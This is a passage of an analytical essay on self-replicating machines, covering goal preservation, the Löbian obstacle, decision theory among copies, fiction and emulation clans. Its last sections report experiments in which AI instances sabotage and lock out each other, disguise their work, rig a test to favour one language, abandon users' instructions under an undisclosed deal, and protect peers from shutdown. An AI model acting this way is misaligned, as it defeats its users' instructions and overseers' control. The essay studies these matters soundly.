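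Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw much the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but are more worried about breeding. Their main objection, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers select for things like milk and fur, which have no bearing on whether they can control the animal, while AI developers select for intelligence, which does affect control. Boudry responds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, so the ease of controlling it is weak evidence about a system that can run a company.

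*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that dog breeders, who knew nothing of genetics, were in the same position for thousands of years. The comparison works less well for exact copies. If one dog in a litter has a hidden tendency to attack in rare circumstances, the others may not, whereas every copy of an AI model with such a tendency has it too.

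Hintze's controller lineage was fully domesticated in Boudry's sense, because the experimenter's program picked every parent. Even so, the parts of the genome that the program didn't score decayed. This supports Müller and colleagues on the limits of breeding, since breeders protect only the traits they measure. It doesn't support Hendrycks's stronger claim, because the story and the facts became garbled rather than selfish.

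Domestication offers the least reassurance about the machines novelists and engineers have usually imagined. A lunar factory that builds others unattended controls its own reproduction from the start, so by Boudry and Friederich's criterion it is feral even if it follows its instructions perfectly. Its makers can still protect the goal by preventing variation. If all the machines descend from one design, copy it exactly and never learn or redesign themselves, both terms of the Price equation are zero. But such machines cannot adapt to anything their makers failed to foresee.

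Once the machines vary, trying to destroy them can make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which leave behind the bacteria best able to resist them. Boudry agrees, and says each axe blow against Goethe's brooms would select for brooms that are harder to destroy. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

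## Would a machine try to keep its goal in its copies?

Von Neumann's automaton does nothing to stop its task from drifting, and neither do Hintze's language models. A more capable machine might try to prevent this, because it could foresee that a copy with a different goal would be less useful to it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification, whatever those goals are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this aim goal-content integrity.

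### Judging the future by present goals

The argument has four premises:

1. The machine has a final goal, meaning one that it doesn't pursue merely as a means to something else, and the goal concerns the future.
2. It compares its options by how well each would serve the goal it has now.
3. What a machine does later depends on the goal it has then.
4. A machine with this goal will usually do more to achieve it than a machine with some other goal.

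So the machine has a reason to keep its goal from changing, both in itself and in any copy it builds. Suppose a lunar factory whose goal is to make metal is deciding what to write on a copy's tape. A copy told to make metal would produce 1,000 tonnes of it, while a copy told to make glass would produce none. The glass factory would do well by its own standard, but the parent compares the copies by how much metal they would make.

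Let U(a) be how well a later action a serves the machine's present goal. A machine that keeps this goal will choose the action with the highest U, so a machine with another goal can't choose an action with a higher one. Changing the goal therefore can't help the present goal and will usually hurt it, as long as the goal affects the world only through the machine's actions.

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving system that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion, and then works against everything it used to value. He expected such systems to modify themselves very carefully. He also expected them to make their goals explicit, even if their makers had left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, because later versions would modify themselves too.

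Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any drive to do it, and a machine could protect its goal in the same way.

Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, so a factory that finds richer ore will still readily change its plans for digging. He also suggests that keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software that can copy itself exactly has little need to preserve any particular body, as long as something carries on with its goal.

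Copying the goal unchanged works if the goal is impersonal. But a factory with the self-referring goal "my factory stands here" would gain nothing from a copy with the same words on its tape, and would do better to write "my parent's factory stands here". So a machine could want to keep its own goal and still have good reason to change it in its copies.

### Machines the argument leaves out

Everitt and three colleagues formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the argument holds under three conditions. The agent must use a model of the world to predict what will happen and score the results by its current goal. It must foresee how changing itself would change its later behaviour. The goal must not itself favour the change.

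Some common learning systems don't meet these conditions. A model-free learner fails the first because it repeats whatever has earned reward before, without predicting what will follow. Q-learning, a standard method, fails the second because it values each action on the assumption that the best actions will follow, even if the action would change how the system behaves. A system that scored each future by the goal it would have *then* would have an incentive to replace its goal with one that is already satisfied.

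Makers might try to prevent all self-modification by writing a penalty for it into the machine's goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that some modifications are useful, such as one that saves computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same, and that it may be hard to permit only those.

The goal also has to cover what happens after the machine stops working. A factory whose goal covered only the metal it smelted itself before it wore out would have no reason to check the instructions on a copy's tape.

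### When changing the goal pays

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. In each, the goal has some effect apart from the actions it leads to, so comparing U(a) and U(b) is no longer enough to determine whether the agent would keep its goal.

A machine may have reason to change its goal if other agents can read it. A trading partner might supply power to a lineage of factories only if it can see that keeping promises is one of their final goals, so the factories may do best to adopt that goal and let the partner inspect it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another example, in which a machine comes to value retribution for its own sake, even when retribution harms it, and reveals this to deter attackers. Its copies could still value retribution after the danger had passed.

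Others may also care what the agent's goals are, like an owner who scraps every factory whose goal he dislikes. Or the agent's goal may be partly about its own goals, as when it aims to become an agent that acts from compassion.

The last exception is that an agent has a reason to delete part of its goal if that part takes a lot of resources to store and apply but will almost never affect a decision. A self-replicating machine would have a stronger reason than most agents, because every copy would use those resources again. Bierce's story shrank in Hintze's experiment without anyone deciding to shorten it, but a planning machine might make such cuts on purpose.

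Protecting a goal also takes time. Suppose one new factory in a thousand has a damaged goal, makes no metal, and passes the damage on to its own copies. After 50 doublings, about 2.5 per cent of the factories would be useless. If checking every tape made each doubling take 1 per cent longer, the lineage would have about 29 per cent fewer factories by the same date. A lineage whose only goal was to make metal would therefore skip the checks, unless the damaged factories did harm or copied themselves faster than the others.

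### Would most goals give a machine this reason?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how a superintelligent agent called Sia would behave if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In one example, Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change her desires, in which case she will certainly choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires have changed, so she has three outcomes to compare: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones.

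If Sia keeps her desires, she can choose the better of the first two outcomes. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If the values she puts on the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two times in three. With ten options instead of two, she would keep them ten times in eleven.

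Gallow therefore considers desire preservation the most plausible of the aims that Bostrom expects nearly all intelligent agents to share, and finds no such general bias towards survival or gathering resources. But not every agent would try to preserve its desires. Suppose that Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button gives her the goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right button gives her the goal of pressing the left one. She could preserve her goal by always pressing the right button, but then she would never achieve it.

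Gallow doesn't estimate how often an agent would face decisions of either kind. The random draw also leaves out what people would usually know about a self-replicating machine's purpose, since they built it. Someone who knows that a factory's goal is to make metal can predict more confidently that it will prefer copies that make metal.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't help him. This matters little for a goal such as producing metal, where output is easy to compare, but more for one such as keeping a mine in good order, where it may be unclear which of two successors would do more to promote it.

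In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler object to the argument's view of rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to achieve it, because the agent still pursues the goal before the change and no longer has it afterward.

A commenter quoted on the paper's LessWrong page replies that AI systems may well judge later states by their present values anyway. The suggested formula is the expected value of

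Σₜ V₀(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t and V₀ measures what the agent values now. The commenter thinks people are likely to build such systems, partly because people are roughly like this themselves. If so, the second premise is true of those systems, whether or not rationality requires it.

The timing problem is also weaker for copying than for self-modification. If a factory whose goal is to make metal mistakenly writes "make glass" on a copy's tape, it still has its own goal while it writes and afterwards, so the mistake always counts against that goal.

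### Could a machine think better of its goal?

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question whether a very intelligent machine would keep judging everything by the goal it started with. (This is not the Müller who wrote about evolvable AI with Steels.) They argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outdid people at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on which goals are worth having. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends.

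A machine with general intelligence might therefore examine its goal and drop it, but being able to reflect on a goal is not a reason to give it up. A factory could understand every argument against covering the Moon with smelters and also see that acting on those arguments would mean less metal. Bostrom allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but he answers that a machine could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires.

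The only evidence about minds that reflect in this way comes from people, who do change their goals. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake, but doesn't yet. He suggests that the decision may serve a goal the person already has, such as becoming someone who cares in that way. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

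A machine might not know either, if its goal is spread across habits about what to dig, what to repair first and when to stop, rather than stored as a separate rule. Bostrom himself says that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision-making before the agent really has them. Nobody could transfer such a goal separately to a better factory, and improving the factory's judgement might also change the goal.

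Before building an improved copy of itself, a factory would have to work out what its goal was, as Omohundro expects. But writing out a goal means interpreting it. If the factory wrote "make metal", it might leave out a restraint that its makers cared about, and it would then preserve a goal that differed slightly from its original one.

### Trusting what a successor proves

Even a machine with a clear goal and a strong wish to preserve it has to judge whether a successor will pursue it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, treats this as an unusual case of delegation, in which the first agent decides exactly what the second will be like but the second is much more intelligent. The first can't check every decision in advance, because if it could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle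 in a report whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. The machine therefore needs general reasons to trust its successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only when they can prove that the action serves their goal. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would approve of building another like it, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

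Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". A machine M₁ is considering whether to build M₂, and both use T. M₂ will take an action b only if it has a proof that b is safe, so M₁ can easily prove

M₂ takes b → □(b is safe)

M₁ needs to conclude that b really is safe. For that it must be able to prove, for any action b that M₂ might choose,

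□(b is safe) → b is safe

This seems harmless, because it only asserts that what T proves is true. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following theorem:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. M₁ can therefore establish that M₂'s proof about b is trustworthy only if M₁'s own system can prove, without relying on M₂, that b is safe, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If T could prove this conditional for every φ, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

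The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to □S → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because it can check its own proofs. Putting S and □S together gives φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □φ.
2. Since T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □S → φ.
3. That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
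4. T can check this proof, so it proves □S. By step 2, it proves φ.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referring sentences of this kind, and offers two replacements that remain consistent. Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an agent can't affirm the soundness of even its own current reasoning, not just a successor's.

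### Why not give each successor a weaker system?

M₁ could get around the theorem by giving M₂ a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine using T₅₀ can prove that it may rely on a successor using T₄₉. But the system weakens with each generation, and a machine using T₀ can't approve any successor in this way.

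This might be acceptable for a job with an end. Forty levels are enough for 40 doublings, and most engineering would not need the stronger systems. But the makers would have to choose the number of generations at the start, and a lineage meant to improve itself indefinitely would eventually run out of levels, no matter how many it started with.

A machine can also use up levels without building successors. *Embedded Agency* treats an agent's future self as another part of its environment. A machine that relies today on whatever it will prove tomorrow needs to trust its future self in the same way it would trust a successor, so it could use up 40 levels in 40 days.

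Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". One of his own suggestions is to let the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean making some of its code off limits.

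### Ways round the obstacle

Another approach limits the length of the proofs. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* describe agents that prove an action safe only up to a fixed depth of reasoning. This avoids the self-reference, but it fails when the successor has to reason beyond that depth, and the need for deeper reasoning may be why the parent built a successor.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) proposes that an agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. M₁ then never has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". The makers have to take that last step themselves, by believing from outside T that what T proves is true. Payor acknowledges that the idea is more than a decade old.

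*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes giving this belief to the machine itself. It argues that any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this within the logic, and that it can extend the same belief to proofs by others. This describes mathematicians fairly well. But if the machine uses the belief as a premise in its planning, it reasons in a stronger system than T. A successor that plans in the same way will use the stronger system too, so the parent again has to trust a system equal to its own.

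Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but they treated proof as the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, offered an alternative method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and improves those probabilities over time. Demski reports a limited tiling result based on this method in *Seeking Collaborators*. A comment on that post attributes a loss of interest in approaches built around Löb's theorem to probabilistic results, which seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious.

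Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) follow this route in *Understanding Trust*, with agents that maximise expected value. Löb's theorem doesn't block such agents, but how they make decisions can still give them a reason to change. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

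Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that pays only loses money, and paying is the wrong choice under the two most popular decision theories. Before the toss, however, being an agent that would pay is worth $45 on average. An agent whose desire for money never changes could therefore want to change how it makes decisions.

Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. That condition fails if a trading partner reads the agent's goals, as in Bostrom's first exception.

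Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never really has to trust a later self. Their first proof for an agent that makes decisions one at a time assumes that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself, which they say is too close to assuming that its decisions are good. They then try to replace this with more realistic assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* identifies a remaining assumption, that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and tries to replace it with the assumption that the agent's errors average out to zero as it learns.

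These theorems also don't guarantee that an agent will leave itself unchanged. An agent with no strict preference for changing itself may be indifferent, so it might still change.

Makers could ask for proof of a particular property instead of trusting a machine's successors in general. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification, now that language models and software verification have improved. If a fixed checker examined each proof, nobody would have to assume that whatever a successor proves is true. But somebody has to state the property exactly, which is feasible for a limit on memory use and much harder for "continue to serve the makers".

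Some self-improving programs rely on tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score best on programming tests. The paper reports a mismatch between a version's score and its potential for further self-improvement. A test of goals could go wrong in the same way if a successor passed it and then built successors that did not share the goal.

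## Do copies of one machine work together?

If a machine overcomes these difficulties and builds a copy with exactly the goal it meant to pass on, the two must then work side by side. Whether they help or obstruct each other depends on whether the goal refers to the machine that holds it, and on how each machine accounts for what the other is likely to do.

### Two builders and one plot

Two exact copies of a machine share a plot with room for only one factory. Each can either build a factory or haul stone for the other. If one builds and the other hauls, the builder's factory gets built. If both build, they get in each other's way and neither finishes. If both haul, no factory gets built because neither lays the stone. A machine scores 10 if it achieves its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The first number in each pair is the first machine's score.

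| | Both want "a factory stands here" | Each wants "my factory stands here" |
|---|---|---|
| First builds, second hauls | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |
| First hauls, second builds | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Both build | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both haul | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With the impersonal goal, which means the same thing in every copy, the machines have nothing to fight over, but they can still fail to coordinate. Two exact copies in exactly the same situation do the same thing, so either both build or both haul, and the factory doesn't get built. They need some difference to act on, such as their serial numbers or which of them is nearer the quarry. They could also choose jobs by each tossing a coin. They will then choose different jobs half the time, and the probability that they match ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

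With the self-referring goal, "my" refers to a different machine in each copy. A machine never gains anything by hauling, but it gains 10 by building if the other hauls, so both build and neither gets a factory. Tossing a coin for the plot would be worth 5 to each on average, so both have a reason to agree to it. But once the coin has landed, the loser gains nothing by hauling, and if it sees a way to take the plot, it has a reason to try.

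### A dilemma between copies

Two machines could instead work separate plots on a shared power line, each aiming only to make as much metal as it can itself. If both keep to half the power, each makes 3 tonnes a day. If both draw as much as they can, the line keeps failing and each makes 1 tonne. If only one overdraws, it makes 5 tonnes and the other makes none.

This is a prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each machine makes more metal by overdrawing, whether the other holds back (5 tonnes instead of 3) or overdraws (1 tonne instead of none), yet both make more if both hold back than if both overdraw. Does it matter that the players are exact copies?

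Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an act by what the act would bring about. The machines choose separately, so neither choice affects the other. If p is the probability that the other machine holds back, then

holding back is worth 3p

overdrawing is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Overdrawing is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. So both machines overdraw, and each makes 1 tonne.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to judge an act by what it should expect to happen, given that it performs the act. A machine's own choice is excellent evidence of what an exact copy will choose. If q is the probability that the other machine makes the same choice, then

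holding back is worth 3q

overdrawing is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Holding back is better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For exact copies q is close to 1, so holding back yields about 3 tonnes, compared with about 1 tonne otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the disagreement to this choice between causal and conditional probabilities. According to the entry, the case for the causal side is that a good decision should produce a good outcome, not just be evidence of one. A machine that holds back does not cause its copy to do the same.

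Evidential theorists can answer that their machines end up with three times as much metal. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) examines the same argument as applied to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor has already done. Greene concedes that evidential theorists tend to end up far richer in that problem, but argues that this doesn't vindicate their theory because the success doesn't generalise.

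Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third view, functional decision theory, on which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a function. Two exact copies compute the same function, so each should ask which output would be best if both produced it, and this favours holding back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion, which he called "superrationality". In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes superrationality as cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent to make it more likely that the opponent cooperates too, and considers extending the idea to civilisations that could never contact each other.

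The copies need not be perfect. In this example, a 71 per cent chance that they make the same choice is enough. But they must be similar in how they make this particular decision. Two factories with the same tape may have had very different experiences of power cuts, and a machine that knows this has weaker evidence about what its copy will choose.

The makers can get both machines to hold back without settling which decision theory is right. If each machine wants to maximize the total metal the two produce, it values the outcome at 6 tonnes when both hold back, 5 when one overdraws and 2 when both do. Holding back is then better whatever the other machine does, so it is the right choice under every theory. A parent machine could also decide before copying itself, when its choice does affect both offspring. Even if it strictly followed causal decision theory, it would write "hold back" on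 their tapes, provided it cared about them equally.

### The Bobs go to war

In Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels, which began in 2016 with *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, a computer engineer named Bob Johansson dies and wakes up as the software that controls a von Neumann probe. He hacks the control system, frees himself from his makers and starts to copy himself. From then on, the copies share Bob's character and memories rather than the probe's task.

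Each copy differs slightly from its parent. By the fourth novel, *Heaven's River* (2020), thousands of Bobs exist, some 24 generations from the first, and they call the accumulated change "replicative drift". One group of Bobs discovers how to avoid it. A review, also called *Heaven's River* (2023), explains that a copy is exact as long as the original stays switched off, though nobody in the novel knows why.

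The reviewer points out in a comment that the Bobs have no way to share memories, so even perfect copies would grow apart as they lived different lives. Their worst quarrel is about how far machines with Bob's powers should involve themselves with other species, a question the original Bob never had to decide. According to Fantasy Literature's *Heaven's River by Dennis E. Taylor*, many of the younger Bobs think the older ones meddle too much. A faction called Starfleet wants no contact with biological species at all.

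SuperSummary's *Heaven's River* describes how the quarrel becomes a war when Starfleet shuts down more than half of the Bobs' communications network with malicious code that someone hid in their standard software ten years earlier. The code is far too sophisticated for Starfleet to have written. Bill, who more or less runs the network, suspects the Skippies, a faction that wants to build a true artificial intelligence. The shutdown cut off the original Bob, which left a Skippy named Hugh free to bargain with an alien machine for the secret of how to build one.

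Starfleet calls off the war, and Hugh defends what he did by saying that the Bobs have no government that could have given him permission. He has a point, since the Bobs seem to have relied on being alike. That worked while there were few of them and they mostly agreed, but they had little else to rely on afterwards. Their common software didn't keep them in agreement, and it gave an attacker a way into all of them at once.

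According to SuperSummary, Bob realizes by the end that his makers built him to be a probe and that other concerns have kept him from the job for centuries. The makers' goal was lost before the first copy, not gradually over 24 generations, because they had installed a person with goals of his own.

### A ruler at war with herself

In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), Anaander Mianaai, Lord of the Radch, is one mind in a great many cloned bodies, which lets her govern an interstellar empire in person. Unlike the Bobs, she has a shared memory, but she ends up in a civil war too. Her ships work similarly. The narrator, Breq, was once the warship *Justice of Toren*, an artificial intelligence that also controlled the bodies of captured people, called ancillaries.

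About a thousand years before the story, Mianaai destroyed the people of a system called Garsedd. SuperSummary's *Ancillary Justice* attributes her division to conflict over what she did there. Ibragimova's *Resisting the Empire* (2021) emphasises a later treaty with a more powerful alien species, which forces the Radch to stop expanding. On this reading, conquest had been an outlet for violence within the empire, and when it stops, that violence emerges as the ruler's conflict with herself. The explanations are compatible, since Garsedd gives her a reason to doubt and the treaty makes her choose a policy. One faction wants to stop expanding and stop making ancillaries, while the other wants to continue both, according to Cannonball Read's *muscle and blood and skin and bones* (2018).

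Mianaai's bodies can split into factions without any copying error. When she is torn between two policies, her bodies can carry out both at once. A ruler with one body could carry out only one at a time, so her indecision would do limited damage. Each of Mianaai's factions has to hide its work from the rest of her, because open war would start as soon as the whole mind admitted the split. The factions therefore jam the system that joins her bodies and feed it false information.

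Mianaai's servants can't tell her factions apart. In SuperSummary's summary of *Ancillary Justice*, one of her bodies enters the control deck of *Justice of Toren* with a code the ship believes is invalid, and the ship obeys anyway. She alters its memory, and it realises that this has happened before. The earlier visitor came from the opposing faction, and the two make many of the same speeches word for word. The ship has no defence against this because it takes orders from anyone who is Mianaai, and both factions would pass an identity check.

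One of Mianaai's bodies later orders the ship to shoot an officer it loves. An ancillary obeys, then turns the gun on Mianaai. She destroys the ship, and a single ancillary, Breq, escapes. Nearly twenty years later Breq obtains an audience and finds two Mianaais waiting, because neither trusts the other to hold the meeting alone. Breq kills one, and open fighting breaks out. The novel ends with Breq working beside the more peaceful faction, though still hoping for revenge on all of Mianaai. Breq had concluded earlier that the two Mianaais were the same despite their differences.

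*Justice of Toren* had also been dividing, more slowly. One group of its ancillaries, called One Esk, sang and collected music for centuries and gradually developed a personality of its own. *Is identity a matter of fragments held together* (2016) quotes a passage in which Breq says the split had always been possible and the ship had guarded against it.

### Copies that accept deletion

Another remedy is to end each copy before it has time to change. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) applies this to emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

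A group could save an emulation when it is rested and at its best, run a new copy of that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. The group could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the most successful. Because no copy works long enough to drift from the saved state, Shulman notes, copies of a single emulation could staff an entire army or police force, which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

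A copy might agree to be deleted if it thinks psychological continuity is what matters in survival, since it may then regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But as Shulman acknowledges, the survey asked about someone who comes after the original, whereas a copy facing deletion would have to take comfort in the survival of its siblings.

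Shulman expects competition to favor lineages whose members accept deletion. If emulations are cheap to copy, employers will add more until wages barely cover the cost of running them. A modest advantage in productivity could then be enough for such a lineage to outbid its rivals. Shulman also observes that a parent who cares equally about its future copies, and about nobody else, would want them to care about one another. The parent machine's solution to the power-line dilemma follows the same reasoning, but applies it to a rule about power instead of to motives.

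Copies that cooperate this well could be dangerous to others. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That would deter people who care about their own lives. A superorganism could replace its losses with new copies, so the deaths would be no worse for it than the routine deletion of copies.

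The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. Evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Resetting every worker also has drawbacks, because copies that adapt to different jobs may have no way to merge what they have learned, and a single template that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

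Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman describes at lower cost. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Copies would need legal protection from theft by other lineages anyway, and extending that protection to dealings between copies of the same emulation would add little expense.

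This seems right for copies that live under a functioning legal system, but it is less helpful for a lineage on the Moon or around another star, where the machines would have to provide the courts as well as the contracts. A commenter on Hanson's post raises a different objection to Shulman, that copies won't form a superorganism if the value they all share is that the individual comes first. This is the self-referring goal again, and more accurate copying would only preserve it.

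### Clans

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson forecasts that all the copies of one person will form a clan, and that most wages will go to members of the thousand most productive clans. He expects copies to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins, so clans would borrow money, accept legal liability, negotiate wages and buy goods as units. Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work, each starting at the beginning of a working day and retiring or ending by the close of that day.

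Hanson predicts that clans will protect this trust by keeping their members from arguing or competing, and that members will bond better if they avoid meeting directly. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he suggests that copies who carry out a plan they made before splitting will feel like one person, while copies who openly disagree will come to see themselves as different people. He therefore expects clans to talk more about early memories, which all members share, than about recent opinions. The Bobs, by contrast, held regular meetings to argue.

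Loyalty within a clan can harm outsiders. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than today's family nepotism. He argues in *Cooperate or Specialize* that modern economies grew by weakening strong families, which had kept people from moving to new towns, changing jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. Firms and cities of emulations would probably avoid depending on any one clan for the same reason.

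Copying also makes collective action easier to undermine. Suppose a clan refuses to work below a certain wage. An employer needs only one member who will accept less and agree to be copied, because copies of that member can fill every post. A single strike-breaker might therefore be enough to defeat a clan, whereas a human trade union can survive a few.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in his Econlib piece that clans would never form. He expects emulations to be docile and to identify with their owners' interests, so they would belong to their owners' teams. If he is right, two copies of the same mind with different owners could spend their working lives on opposite sides.

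### Three instances and one program

Developers can now give copies of one AI model conflicting goals and observe how they behave. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one such experiment. Researchers started three copies of the same model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

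The finished program can't be in three languages at once, just as the plot has room for only one factory. Instances of every model the researchers tested soon treated the others as deliberate opponents. They locked one another out, shut down one another's work and disguised their own. Some of the software they used to do this copied itself.

The models differed greatly in how the fight ended. In most runs with the two earliest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one instance shut out the rest by force or the fight never ended. Dozens of these runs were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one instance won by force and then gave up its advantage, and the truce came later. Other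 runs ended because all but one instance gave up.

In many of the successful runs, the instances left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict to one another and asked for a human to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 instances instead held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. In one contest, the instance working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the others conceded. This ended the conflict, but two instances had abandoned their users' instructions under a deal those users had never seen.

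The experiment had no groups that mixed different models, so it can't show whether being copies made a truce easier or harder to reach. But being copies was clearly not enough, since the instances in every run had identical weights, and some models made peace almost every time while others seldom did. The instances had the same training and dispositions, but their users gave them conflicting goals.

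*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that every model tested would sometimes protect another model from shutdown without being told to. This may not be loyalty to other machines, because the replication *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found no significant difference when the colleague at risk was a human employee facing dismissal.

### When acting alike is the problem

Anthropic's researchers also gave groups of instances compatible goals and found that some groups failed in the same way as the two builders. When 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their separate working versions of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

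Those collisions are harmless, but others cause problems. In one test, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. They had no other way to coordinate, so they all decided to keep repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The plan would have worked well for any one agent if the others hadn't thought of it too.

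A repeated prisoner's dilemma gave a similar result. The agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but it led them all to defect at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Evidential decision theorists are right that similar agents tend to choose alike. But the agents still have to conclude from this that they should cooperate, and these apparently didn't.

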